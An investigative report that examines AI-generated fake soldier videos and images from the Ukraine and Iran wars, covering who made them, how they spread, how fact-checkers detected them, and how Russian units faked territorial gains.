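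The strongest evidence that the videos were fake was probably the account that posted them. A real conscript might have an odd helmet or a strange accent, but @fantomoko had posted videos of dozens of men crying in the same kind of vehicle. Some of the videos had an AI video generator's logo, and one showed a man crying tears of blood.

### From weeping to reports from the front

The videos continued after the battle left the headlines, and their content changed. On 19 December 2025 Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD), a government body under the National Security and Defense Council, described a new wave on TikTok. The generated soldiers spoke of collapsing defences, Russian troops getting through on the flanks and commanders who did not care, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers on TikTok* (2025). By the time the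 CCD issued another warning on 19 January, the soldiers were complaining of shortages of food and equipment, Kohanets reported in *Ukraine Warns AI Fake “Soldier Videos” Flood Social Media*.

*A unit in a swamp, a soldier without a name* (2026), from the Ukrainian military's news service ArmyInform, analyzed one such clip in February. In it, an unnamed soldier talked about his abandoned unit. His lips did not match the sound, and the clip came from a new TikTok account with no history.

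Other fakes show invented officers. In the spring of 2026, Polish Facebook users shared pictures of a very overweight man in Ukrainian uniform, said to be an officer in charge of mobilisation, as proof that foreign aid was not going where it should. According to Detector Media's *Fake about an "obese Ukrainian officer"* (2026), the Polish fact-checkers at Demagog traced him to a generated TikTok video in which he says that his team opposes a ceasefire. One post drew more than 1,000 reactions, and many commenters thought the man was real. The TikTok profile linked to a closed Telegram channel, where applicants were asked which country Crimea belongs to.

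### What Sensity counted

The most ambitious analysis of these videos comes from Sensity, which says it worked with intelligence agencies inside and outside Ukraine. Accounts differ on how many of these videos it found to be fake. *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the company found more than 1,000 similar videos and identified a core set of 60 manipulated with AI. The CCD cited the same research as having found more than 1,000 synthetic videos, according to Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*. Many genuine videos of exhausted soldiers exist, and a collection of "similar" clips could easily include some. Sixty is the safer figure for what Sensity established, though the true total is almost certainly higher.

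Sensity's *Cognitive Warfare is Now Global, Digital, and Persistent* reports that some makers swapped the faces of Russian "actors" onto Ukrainian soldiers, while others generated faces that belong to nobody or gave the speakers synthetic voices. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien add that some videos are composite footage, which makes inconsistencies harder to find.

Sensity also describes how the clips usually spread. A new or anonymous account uploads one to TikTok or Telegram, and the makers can discard it if it gets little response. If it attracts likes and comments, other users repost it on X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, where recommendation algorithms favour emotional material. Pro-Russian military bloggers and websites such as the pro-Kremlin Pravda network then pick up the story.

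Sensity's *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain* sorts the videos by purpose. A military kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Sensity's version begins with a fake witness and an emotional complaint, then discredits commanders and makes the situation look hopeless, and finally presents surrender as reasonable. Sensity argues that Ukrainian troops see nearly all of these steps, while Ukrainian civilians mostly see reasons to distrust the state, and Western viewers see exhausted or underage soldiers who make further support look futile.

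Sensity's account is a useful description of the content, but it doesn't demonstrate a plan. The company infers the makers' intentions from the videos, and people copying videos that had already drawn views might produce much the same pattern. It also argues that the campaign can work even if most people don't believe the videos and no single one goes viral, which leaves little evidence that could count against the claim. Sensity sells detection tools and has a commercial interest in the threat being large.

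### The Polish soldiers

In October 2025 a video appeared to show Polish soldiers calling for the seizure of Lviv, a Ukrainian city that belonged to Poland before the Second World War. It carried the visible watermark of Veo, Google's video generator. A much larger batch of videos appeared in July 2026 on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. Polskie Radio's *AI-generated videos of fake ‘Polish soldiers’ bashing Ukraine spark disinformation alarm* (2026) describes men in uniform answering an interviewer's questions. They insulted Ukrainians, blamed refugees for crime, attacked the EU and the Polish government, and brought up the Volhynia massacres, in which Ukrainian nationalists killed Polish civilians during the Second World War.

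The fact-checkers at Konkret24 found that a single YouTube channel had posted more than 50 of these clips, the most popular of which had nearly 300,000 views. The headline of Kyiv Post's *Russian AI Deepfakes Posing as Polish Soldiers Rack Up 300,000 Views* (2026) makes that figure look like the total for the campaign, but nobody has published a total.

NASK, a Polish state research institute, found awkward phrasing typical of translation from Russian, stray Cyrillic characters, and uniforms closer to Russian and Belarusian ones than to Polish ones, which it presented as signs of a possible Russian link. According to Kyiv Post's firmer summary, Polish authorities said that Kremlin-linked actors used the videos. The linguistic traces are good evidence that a Russian speaker, or someone working from a Russian script, helped make the clips, but they don't show whether that person worked for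 the Russian state. The uniforms are weaker evidence, since a generator might produce the wrong uniform regardless of who writes the prompt.

The fake Polish soldiers were also meant for a different audience than the Ukrainian ones. A Polish private's opinion of refugees might matter to Polish voters, but Ukrainians in Pokrovsk have no reason to care about it. Poland is one of Ukraine's main supporters, and a soldier's complaint about Ukrainians carries some authority there because he would be among the first to fight if the war spread.

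### An old clip comes back

The weeping 23-year-old reappeared on 27 August 2026, when an X account called @EyeOfGermany posted a 59-second video that opened with him. The rest of the video showed supposed scenes of officials seizing men in the street, as well as a second weeping soldier. In a German caption, the account claimed that rich Ukrainians paid between 2,500 and 30,000 dollars to escape service while the poor went to the front. In *Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help*, Malashenko (2026) checked the footage of both soldiers with the detection tool Sightengine, which put the likelihood of AI generation at 99 percent for the first and 92 percent for the second. She found the first clip on Facebook as early as 3 November 2025, on a profile that gave Moscow as its location.

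By then Euronews, DW, France 24 and several others had debunked the clip, TikTok had deleted the original account, and Ukraine's draft age was still 25. The new post used the video slightly differently, to make an argument about class and German aid. None of the earlier information was attached to the video, so someone who saw it in August had no particular reason to know it was nearly ten months old.

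### Did the Russian state make them?

The CCD calls the clips Russian information attacks, and ArmyInform treats them as Russian psychological operations. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske and two Ukrainian research firms, also attributes the viral soldier video of May 2026 to Russia. The suspicion is reasonable. Russia clearly benefits from the videos, which appeared as Russian forces pressed on Pokrovsk, repeated claims that Russian propagandists have made about mobilisation since 2022, and resembled one another across many languages.

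The better evidence of state involvement concerns who spread the clips. AFP found them on Rezident, a Telegram channel that poses as a Ukrainian insider. Ukraine's security service listed the channel in 2022 as acting in Russia's interests. In January 2026 the analysis firm OpenMinds placed it in a group reportedly linked to the 85th centre of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. If that is right, Russian intelligence helped promote some of the videos. It may not have made them, since Rezident could have reposted a stranger's TikTok clips.

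AFP also looked at more than 70 accounts that had shared the material in German, French, Polish and Slovak. Pablo Maristany de las Casas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told AFP that the creators carefully erase their tracks and that the accounts did not necessarily show signs of coordination. Alice Lee of NewsGuard would not rule out a coordinated operation, given how similar the videos are, but AFP reported no clear evidence of one. Sensity, whose work the CCD cites in its case against Russia, also thinks platform algorithms drive the spread more than central direction does.

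Money is a plausible motive for some of the makers. Lee pointed out that individual users may be trying to earn from TikTok traffic. The war also draws viewers on YouTube, where DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) documents a network of channels with synthetic presenters and invented headlines. One person who uploaded a video of wounded soldiers leaving Pokrovsk stated in the description that it was AI-generated, but others then shared it as real.

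The posts from @fantomoko don't fit a Russian military operation very well either. Detector Media found that the account also showed figures in uniforms with a Russian flag, and that its themes ranged from tearful complaints about forced service to a person holding a Ukrainian flag near the Kremlin. That looks more like someone seeking views, though an intelligence officer might post a few such clips as cover. Pro-Ukrainian accounts use the method as well. AFP found TikTok videos of supposed Russian soldiers complaining about their equipment, many with signs of AI.

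Most likely several kinds of people made these videos, some for the Russian state and some for money or attention, and pro-Russian channels promoted whatever suited them. An account's profile is weak evidence of who runs it. Another TikTok account behind the desertion clips had the display name "Orc from Kharkov", which combines a Ukrainian insult for Russian soldiers with the Russian spelling of a Ukrainian city. AFP thought the name was probably a pose, because a Russian sympathiser in Kharkiv would be taking an extreme risk by running so conspicuous an account.

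The companies probably have better evidence. A company that runs a video generator can often tell which account produced a video, and a platform can see who uploaded it and from where. OpenAI told AFP that it had investigated, but gave no details. TikTok said that it had deleted the accounts that appeared to be behind the videos, which left outside researchers with saved copies and screenshots.

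## Who made the fake American soldiers of the Iran war?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Within days people were sharing AI images of American commandos supposedly captured by Iran, along with videos of weeping American soldiers much like the earlier Ukrainian ones. Nobody has identified who made the capture images, although they suited a claim an Iranian official made a few days later. Many of the weeping-soldier videos came from accounts seeking followers or money. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found more than 110 separate AI fakes about the war in its first two weeks.

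### "Delta Force" in captivity

In the most widely shared images, men in American combat gear walk in line with their hands behind their backs, or kneel before Iranian flags and a portrait of Khamenei while masked gunmen stand over them. Captions described them as members of Delta Force, a US special operations unit. Some posts claimed that these men had seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

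An X user posted the images on 3 March, according to MEAWW's *Are the images showing American soldiers detained in Iran real?* (2026). On 6 March a Facebook profile published a set of four with a story about a failed secret mission and a supposed Iranian warning, "This is Iran, not Venezuela." That post drew more than 19,000 reactions, as Arpa (2026), in *Images claiming U.S. soldiers captured by Iran are AI-generated*, found for the Bangladeshi fact-checkers Dismislab. A paying X subscriber's post reached about three million views, according to The Quint's *Do These Images Show US Army Delta Forces Being Captured in Iran?*

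Google's marks quickly exposed the images as AI-generated. Gemini, the company's AI assistant, adds a small sparkle logo to the bottom-right corner of the pictures it makes. Google's tools also embed SynthID, an invisible watermark that the company's detector can read. Arpa found that somebody had cropped the logo from the copies circulating in Bangladesh, but SynthID was still there. Full Fact's *Viral images of ‘US soldiers captured in Iran’ are AI-generated* reported the same watermark in all three images it checked. One of them also bore the date 18 April 2026, which was still in the future.

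The marks show whose software made the images but not who used it, and the evidence on who did is weak. According to *Iran's AI disinformation campaign*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, a Russian-run account posted images of captured Delta Force members, but it may have copied them from another source. The article also says that Iranian outlets, including the Tehran Times, shared "the image", which could mean the captured soldiers or a fake picture of a downed B-2 bomber.

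A related fake seems to have started as a joke. It shows Iranian soldiers leading three Americans away from a B-2, though a B-2 has a crew of two. Full Fact (2026) traced it to an X account whose owner confirmed making it as a parody. Other people then shared it as news of an Iranian victory.

### Did the images support the official claim?

On 7 March Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, wrote on X that, according to reports he had received, several American soldiers were prisoners and Washington was pretending they had died in action. He also accused the Americans of gradually raising their death toll to hide the true number, according to Shafaq News' *Iran claims US prisoners in expanding regional conflict* (2026). ASL19's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* (2026) notes that in those same days he said more than 500 US troops had died, when the confirmed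 figure was six.

The death toll did rise in stages, but for an ordinary reason. On 8 March, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that a service member wounded a week earlier had died the night before (CENTCOM, *Statements*, 2026).

The Facebook post shows that the images appeared at least one day before Larijani's claim. If MEAWW has the date right, they appeared four days before it. So nobody made them to illustrate what he said. He didn't say who had told him about the prisoners, so he may have been repeating a rumour that the images had started. But in the statement that news outlets quoted, he doesn't mention a raid, Delta Force or pictures, and he says the prisoners were soldiers whom Washington had listed as dead.

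After 7 March, other people combined the two stories. On 8 March an X account called @AFGDefense posted two of the images and wrote that Iranian officials had "officially confirmed" a failed raid on Tehran and the capture of 173 Delta Force soldiers. *173 American Delta Force Soldiers Were NOT Captured In Iran* (Tereszcuk, 2026) found the Gemini logo still visible on one of the images. Larijani had said "several", and nobody has explained where the number 173 came from. Jill Stein, a former US Green Party presidential candidate, shared the claim about the failed raid, according to MEAWW's *Is Jill Stein’s claim US Delta Force members captured*.

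On 10 March another X account announced that Iran had released a video of the captives. Its handle, @lran_prees, looks like a misspelt "Iran press" with a lower-case L in place of the capital I. The video repeated the kneeling scenes from the still images and added real footage of pastors praying over Trump in the Oval Office. Larijani's claim and the video now seemed to confirm each other. There is no evidence that Larijani's office made or posted any of this material.

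The genuine footage also made the video harder to test. When Payne (2026) submitted the whole file for *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Troops Captured In Iran*, the detection tool Hive Moderation gave it a score of 41.4 percent and rated it as probably not AI-generated. Sharon (2026), in *Iran captures US soldiers?*, got a score of 94.4 percent from the same tool. Gemini, Google's assistant, correctly found Google's SynthID watermark in the soldiers' scenes but wrongly told Payne that the prayer dated from March 2025. Sharon traced the prayer to a video released on 5 March 2026.

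### Central Command's rebuttals

CENTCOM denied Larijani's claim within hours. Its spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, said the Iranian regime was "doing everything it can to peddle lies and deceive" (Dawn, *US Central Command denies Iranian claim of captured American soldiers*, 2026). Hawkins had an obvious interest in denying the claim, but other evidence supports him. Iran would have gained a great deal by showing real prisoners, and it never did. There was still no reliable report of an American in Iranian captivity a month later, when Payne (2026) examined another fake in *FAKE Image Shows 'Captured' American In Iran Wearing Authentic U.S. Military Uniform*.

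That fake appeared on 5 April, just after Iran had shot down an American F-15E and US special forces had rescued its two crew members. Somebody posted a generated photograph of the rescue the same day, so people on both sides of the war had a picture of the outcome they wanted. Several prominent Republican officials shared the rescue photograph as real, according to *Fake AI Photo of F-15 Crew Rescue in Iran* (2026).

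On 8 March, CENTCOM also posted a "fact check" montage of claims from unofficial accounts as evidence that the Iranian regime was "constantly peddling lies", according to Task & Purpose's *Military families face waves of AI videos meant to sow discord*. Blaming the regime was fair for Larijani's claim, but the montage could show only that the unofficial accounts' claims were false, not that they came from Tehran. At least one such fake, the B-2 crew, apparently came from a parody account.

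### Soldiers who ask for followers

The weeping soldiers often openly asked viewers for follows and likes. In one clip, a woman in uniform, surrounded by snow, tells her parents that she is freezing but standing her ground for America, then asks, "Do I earn your follow and your thumbs up yet?" In another, posted on 12 April, the speaker says it is almost Christmas and asks viewers to tap the red plus sign on her profile.

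In *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, a report for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) found at least 11 TikTok, Facebook and YouTube accounts that mainly posted such videos. They had more than 174,000 followers and 29.6 million views between them. Average views per account ranged from 628 to 466,192, so a few accounts probably drew most of the audience. Some videos carried AI labels, but commenters still seemed to take the soldiers for real people.

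The simplest way to profit from videos of crying soldiers is through the payments that social media companies make to some creators of popular videos. These accounts may not have earned money that way, because Facebook said that the pages Tuquero asked about were not monetised. Other accounts tried to send viewers elsewhere. In one video, a weeping AI-generated soldier promoted a "shop link" in the account's profile, but the profile had no link. A Facebook page called Brave Marine, with 31,000 followers, linked to a site with job listings for a maritime company. The phone number in the site's registration had previously appeared in fraud campaigns.

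Many of the accounts had no visible way of making money. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, told Tuquero that such accounts may first gather followers with sympathetic or angry posts and only later add links to things for sale. This is plausible, so an account with nothing to sell could be a business that hasn't started selling yet, a propaganda outlet or somebody's hobby.

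### Jessica Foster

Jessica Foster, the most successful of the invented American soldiers, predates the war. A blonde woman in Army uniform, she first appeared on Instagram at Thanksgiving in 2025 and had more than a million followers within four months. *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes more than 50 photos and videos of her. She poses with a fighter jet, holds the captive Maduro, and walks across a tarmac with Trump on the first day of the strikes on Iran. Her insignia vary by picture, showing her as a staff sergeant, a graduate of the Army's Ranger School or a one-star general. An Army spokeswoman said officials could find no record of her.

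The account had no AI label and led followers to OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with makers of pornography, which requires its creators to be verified adults. When Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) asked about Foster for *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving*, OnlyFans said that her account on the site belonged to a creator who had proved her identity. The pictures there seemed to show a real woman who kept her face out of view. OnlyFans later told the Post that it had removed the account for breaking its rules, and Foster moved to Fanvue, a smaller competitor that allows AI models. Silverman and Mantzarlis counted ten accounts, including Foster's, that used fake celebrity pictures to steer people towards paid sites. Together they had nearly three million followers.

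Foster's follower count doesn't show that she had duped a million patriots, the claim under which an article by Diaz (2026) appeared in *Post-truth and beyond*. Many commenters admired her or asked why she never replied, but others pointed out that she was AI, and some followers may not have cared.

Nobody has named her maker or published the account's income. The closest comparison is Emily Hart, an invented conservative nurse whom a 22-year-old medical student in northern India created for older Trump supporters. He made a few thousand dollars a month, according to ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026). That is enough money to motivate a student who has no interest in American politics.

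### What military families reported

The fake videos reached people waiting for news of real soldiers. Thirteen US service members had died by 15 April. Shannon Razsadin, who runs the Military Family Advisory Network, told Tuquero that the videos "heighten anxiety" among families already dealing with many unknowns. She also worried about trust, because military branches and support organisations use the same social media platforms to give families verified information.

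Corie Weathers, an Army spouse, described to Task & Purpose a confusing mix of real war footage, "cinematic" AI videos and cheerful official posts praising the military community. She said families only wanted to know whether their service member was safe or about to deploy. The fakes were only part of the problem she described, and better official information would have helped with the rest.

Ellen Gustafson, who heads We the Veterans & Military Families, said that some people were reusing images of real soldiers who had died. She had seen fake fundraising pages and AI pictures of statues of dead Americans in Tehran. "Who knows whose agenda that is?" she asked. She also thought that emotional videos damaged troop morale. She and Razsadin are well placed to hear what families are saying, but they are advocates and offered no measurements of anxiety or morale.

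In September 2025, six months before the war, Gustafson's organisation released public service announcements about criminals and foreign adversaries who use generative AI against troops, veterans and their families. Shane (2025) reported in *That's not a real soldier* that every person in one shot of the campaign's video was computer-generated. The campaign, called Homefront Sentinel, concentrated on identity theft and financial fraud, and nobody seems to have tested whether people who saw it were better at recognising the weeping soldiers as fake. It was sensible to warn about criminals and hostile governments together, because a family watching a video cannot tell which of them made it.

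### Propaganda or business?

A single clip could serve either purpose. In early April, X accounts that followed the war shared a video of a crying woman in US uniform. *Does this video show a US soldier crying* (Tuquero, 2026) quotes her as saying that she misses her family every day but is "still here, serving my country." One poster attributed a much more political message to her, that the troops were tired, had not chosen the war and wanted peace. One X post of the video had 4.4 million views. The video's maker may have wanted only sympathy and likes, and whoever wrote the caption may have added the politics.

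The case that a hostile operation was responsible comes mainly from Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* (2026) examined 47 accounts with more than 40 million views, whose posts showed distressed American soldiers, military funerals and grieving children. The report attributed the accounts to an operation linked to earlier Iran-aligned campaigns. One account published seven videos within a minute. Another had posted humorous AI clips featuring children before the war, then switched to war videos and gained 17 million views. Hundreds of the videos seemed to come from two or three prompts, according to Cyabra's *How Iran Uses AI-Generated Content* (2026).

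Either a propaganda office or a business might work like this. Spammers also automate their posts, and people who earn money from views have a reason to switch to a war that is drawing attention. Imitation may also explain some of the similarity, as with the Ukrainian clips. PolitiFact's *Video of toddler crying over US service member killed in Iran* found several viral versions of one clip, with people of different ethnicities in different clothes. Cyabra's better evidence is the repeated use of hashtags such as #standwithiran, which would be an odd choice for someone trying to attract American military families, though they could be aimed at a different audience. According to PolitiFact, Meta removed an Iran-linked network with 294 Instagram accounts in March but said that it had seen no new campaign connected to the war. This is only modest evidence against Cyabra's view, because such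 operations take time to set up.

Another security company suspected a different country. dotNex's *Influence Operations on TikTok During the Iran War* (2026) describes 110 accounts featuring invented American soldiers as foreign and probably linked to China. Unrelated accounts had posted the same Indonesian text about a volcanic eruption with US Army hashtags attached, which is good evidence of a shared source. The evidence for a link to China is weaker, because it rests partly on interface labels in traditional Chinese characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong rather than the mainland. The accounts reached few people, averaging about 74 views per post.

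dotNex couldn't settle on what the videos were for, either. It likened them to Iranian propaganda about American despair, but also thought that they were meant to make the war seem normal and US morale seem high. About 30 percent of the accounts with female soldiers later advertised products in English and Spanish. dotNex suggests that somebody may build up such accounts and then sell or rent them to different clients. If so, the same account could work for a government one month and a shop the next. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, raised a similar possibility about Foster, whose followers somebody could one day use to spread wartime propaganda.

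Profit may also explain some of the faked captures. An AFP report in Digital Journal found that many AI fakes about the war, including videos of captured US troops on their knees, came from X accounts with paid blue checkmarks, which can make an account eligible for a share of revenue. Attractive women in uniform, the basis of Foster's business, also appeared on Iran's side. Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength* identified a TikTok network whose videos of invented female fighter pilots from Iran, which bars women from combat roles, had more than 25 million views within days.

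A soldier's tears or a flag in the background are poor evidence of motive. Payment records would be better, but the platforms hold those, along with the upload records for the Ukrainian clips. The poster is sometimes known. Raw Story's *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video* (2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 Trump posted an AI video of US service members kneeling on a runway. They were praying, whereas the AI-generated Americans shown kneeling in March had represented defeat.

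## Why do armies fake footage of their own soldiers?

In 2026 Russian units and pro-war bloggers posted composite footage showing Russian soldiers and flags in Ukrainian towns that Russian forces did not hold. Some of the makers probably wanted to persuade their commanders that they had met a deadline. Others seem to have wanted the public to think that Russia was advancing faster than it was.

Much of the evidence comes from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front line from public material. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) lists 35 suspected videos from 1 June to 30 August.

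### Why a flag is worth faking

Russian officials, units and bloggers regularly present video of soldiers raising a flag as proof that Russia has taken a village, and analysts abroad study the same footage to work out where the front line runs. From at least September 2025, Russian soldiers exploited this by entering places their army did not control and raising a flag for the camera. NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) cites Ukrainian officials who described pairs of infantrymen creeping to the edges of villages near the town of Dobropillia just to film themselves with a flag before Ukrainian troops killed them.

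AI lets a unit produce an image of its soldiers in a settlement without sending anyone there. Sources in Ukraine's military command told BBC News Ukraine in September that infiltration was still Russia's main tactic. Russian troops turned to AI when they could not get even a small assault group into a settlement, according to a summary of the BBC's report in NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026).

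ISW thinks the makers film front-line settlements specifically to give an AI model reference material. Detection software pointed to Sora and to Seedance, ByteDance's video generator. The makers often cut between a close-up of a soldier with a flag and a wide view of the settlement so that the two look like one scene. They also pan and zoom, which leaves the generated soldier on screen only briefly. Some montages also include genuine flag-raisings.

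### The oversized soldier at Bilyi Kolodiaz

On 27 July 2026 a Russian blogger called Divgen posted a video of a soldier raising a flag on the eastern edge of Bilyi Kolodiaz, a village in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. He credited the 127th Motorised Rifle Regiment with capturing it. The soldier was far too large for his surroundings and abruptly vanished. Both Russian and Ukrainian sources said that AI had altered the video. The Russian sources' agreement is good evidence because pro-war Russians had little reason to embarrass their own army.

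The regiment had been under pressure for months. According to the Ukrainian corps fighting in the area, Yevgeny Nikiforov, the general in charge of Russia's Northern Grouping of Forces, appointed a commission in January to find out why the advance there had stalled. An assault by the regiment failed in April. In May Russian sources credited it with taking another village, Karaichne, but ISW assessed that Russia still did not control it at the end of August. Another Russian blogger, Anatoliy Radov, suggested that the original Bilyi Kolodiaz footage came from a private chat used by the unit's commander and that someone altered it. If he is right, whoever altered it had access to the regiment's own material.

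On 30 July a Telegram channel that reports on the Northern Grouping said that Nikiforov had dismissed the regiment's commander and one of its battalion commanders over the video. The Russian Defence Ministry announced the "liberation" of Bilyi Kolodiaz about a week after the video appeared. Ukraine's General Staff said at the time that Russian troops were still 10 kilometres away. If the dismissals happened, the army punished two officers over a fake capture that the ministry then announced as fact.

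### The jumping flag at Dobropillia

In October Russian commanders told Putin that they had taken Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region, and he publicly announced its fall. The Defence Ministry circulated drone footage of a soldier waving a Russian flag from the window of a badly damaged building. Ruslan Leviev, head of the Conflict Intelligence Team, an open-source investigation group, noticed that the flag suddenly changes position, as though it had been attached to the pole by its opposite edge. He ruled out video compression and sensor errors as explanations and said that "without question" the fragment was fake, the Financial Times reported.

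On 20 October the head of Zelensky's office, Kyrylo Budanov, said Ukraine still held the town. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Financial Times also reported on 9 November, nearly three weeks after Putin's announcement, that Ukrainian troops were holding their lines inside Dobropillia. At the end of the month the nearest Russian-held ground was 1.4 kilometres from the main road north, according to *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), a newsletter that measures the front line each week. Russian troops were close enough to make Putin's claim much more plausible than the one about Bilyi Kolodiaz.

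Nobody has established who made the Dobropillia clip, as h.ua's *Російські військові використовували дипфейки для тверджень про захоплення Добропілля та Білого Колодязя* (2026) points out. The ministry posted it, but someone else may have made it.

### Counting the fakes

ISW found at least eight suspected videos in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software flagged at least ten of the 35 as AI-altered with high confidence. Analysts suspected the others mainly because of visible flaws, such as a flag that melts into a roof in Mykolaipillia or oversized soldiers in Dolynka.

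ISW believes the true number is higher, because the software sometimes misses alterations that a trained observer can see. The count also starts late. ISW dates its first sighting of an AI-altered flag video to 11 June, but UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reported that ISW had already described AI-generated flag-raisings along the front in an assessment of 11 May. The Dobropillia clip is not among the 35 because it appeared in October.

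The fakes continued after ISW stopped counting, and not all of them involved flags. In mid-November a Russian blogger posted a clip of a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka, which ISW cited as AI-altered. The blogger credited the strike to Russia's 3rd Army Corps, which ISW had already linked to suspected fakes, according to *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026).

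Russian sources have also used the technique to hide territorial losses. On 12 August Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had liberated 26 settlements in one sector. Two days later a Russian source posted footage that seemed to show Russian soldiers still holding several of them. Detection software indicated with high confidence that AI had altered the scenes from six settlements.

### Did Moscow order it?

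ISW calls the faking a "grassroots effort" by several bloggers and a subset of Russian units. It has seen at least ten regiments and brigades named in the videos, a small part of the Russian army. The units most often named also had something to hide. The blogger Voin DV credited the 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade with seizing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. In March, before most of these videos appeared, a Ukrainian military observer reported that the brigade's own army command had investigated it and found it had exaggerated its gains.

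The Defence Ministry reposted several of the units' videos despite visible faults, and ISW found suspected AI footage on the channels of the state news agency TASS and the 3rd Combined Arms Army. On 27 August the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, claimed that Russia had captured Pyskunivka, and detection software flagged several scenes that supposedly showed Russian soldiers there. Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall* reports that in May Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation had already said a clip from the same village, showing surrendering soldiers and a flag, was AI-made.

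ISW thinks the videos come from individual units and bloggers, but it also calls their use part of a "deliberate cognitive warfare campaign" to make a Russian victory look inevitable. Both could be true if units make the clips for their own reasons and the ministry spreads the ones that suit it. The ministry may also have been careless, or deceived by its own units, and its reposts alone don't show which explanation is right. There is better evidence that units and bloggers make the videos than that anyone in Moscow planned them.

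### How a false capture becomes an order

People familiar with the Kremlin told the Financial Times that Putin's demand for breakthroughs at any cost encourages commanders to invent them. One source described an officer boasting to his colonel that he has taken a settlement. The colonel tells a general, the general tells a lieutenant general, and the claim then reaches the General Staff and finally Putin. By then, the source said, "our troops are already retreating."

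The next orders assume that the army holds the settlement and can attack from it. A unit might have to advance on a second village from one the enemy still occupies, or artillery crews might hold their fire on ground they believe is friendly. The source added that "Stalin shot people for doing this."

*Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026), a Finnish news report, cites a Russian war blogger's similar complaint that distorted reports create a false picture of the battlefield as they go up the chain of command. But neither he nor the Financial Times's anonymous source identified a specific order that resulted from a specific AI video. It is also unclear how far up the chain the fakes themselves get. The headline of UNN's *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине* (2026) states that generals have begun showing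 Putin fake victories, but the text says only that commanders "probably" pass him the videos.

The false reports predate the AI videos. ISW says that Gerasimov and other commanders had been publicly exaggerating Russian gains since January, a habit Russian bloggers call "pretty reports". A commander who had to show his superiors a flag once had to risk soldiers to film it. With AI he can fake the footage, which endangers no one until his superiors act on the report.

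Foreign governments may hear the same claims. On 3 July Putin held a staged meeting with commanders and greatly exaggerated Russian gains in Kostiantynivka, a city in the Donetsk region. At least four suspected AI videos of soldiers waving flags in the city appeared on 3 and 4 July. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said Putin stressed the capture in a call with Trump on 4 July. There is no evidence that Trump saw the videos, and Putin could have made the claim without them.

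Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects the exaggeration to continue because the Kremlin faces no pressure at home to correct it. An army in trouble also has more reason to exaggerate. By the end of November, Russia had lost more ground than it gained for six reporting periods in a row, according to Jomini of the West.

### The dismissed commander

On 5 December 2026 the military analyst Rob Lee reported that the Russian command had recently removed a regiment commander for presenting AI-altered videos as evidence of advances that never happened. The regiment belonged to the Central Grouping of Forces, which is fighting around Dobropillia. ISW relayed the report the same day. If true, the report would be the best evidence so far that officers use these videos to deceive their superiors as well as the public.

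The dismissal is not well established. Lee is a respected specialist on the Russian military, but the commander is unnamed, Russian military officials have not commented, and ISW could not verify the report, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Commander Reportedly Fired After AI-Faked Battlefield “Victories”*. Nobody has connected the commander with the flag at Dobropillia.

The July report gives some support to Lee's account. It named the regiment and the general, though it came from a single Telegram channel. Two unconfirmed reports, about different formations and four months apart, make it more likely that Russian commanders have punished someone over faked footage. ISW couldn't say whether the dismissal Lee reported was an isolated case or part of an attempt to stop the lying. Officers may also lose their jobs for being caught rather than for lying, since the ministry has kept posting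 such clips.

### Mapping the front from video

Analysts who map the war from video first locate the footage by matching buildings, roads and treelines to satellite images. If it shows Russian soldiers, the analysts conclude that Russian soldiers reached that spot. They judge separately whether Russia controls it, based on whether the soldiers stayed and what else is known about the area.

Infiltrators with flags had already made it harder to judge whether an army had advanced. ISW (2026) explained in August that it had added a separate layer to its maps for infiltrations, so that a few men who slipped behind the line would not count as an advance. In AI-altered footage, the soldiers may never have been there, so an analyst who accepted such a clip could still put a false infiltration on the map.

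Checking the location can't expose composite footage, and several Russian bloggers posted maps or reference points with their videos to make that check easier. ISW now advises examining the soldiers and flags instead for wrong proportions, inconsistent shadows and figures that disappear. This works as long as the generators make such mistakes, but ISW expects the forgers to improve and says suspected fakes are increasingly getting past detection software.

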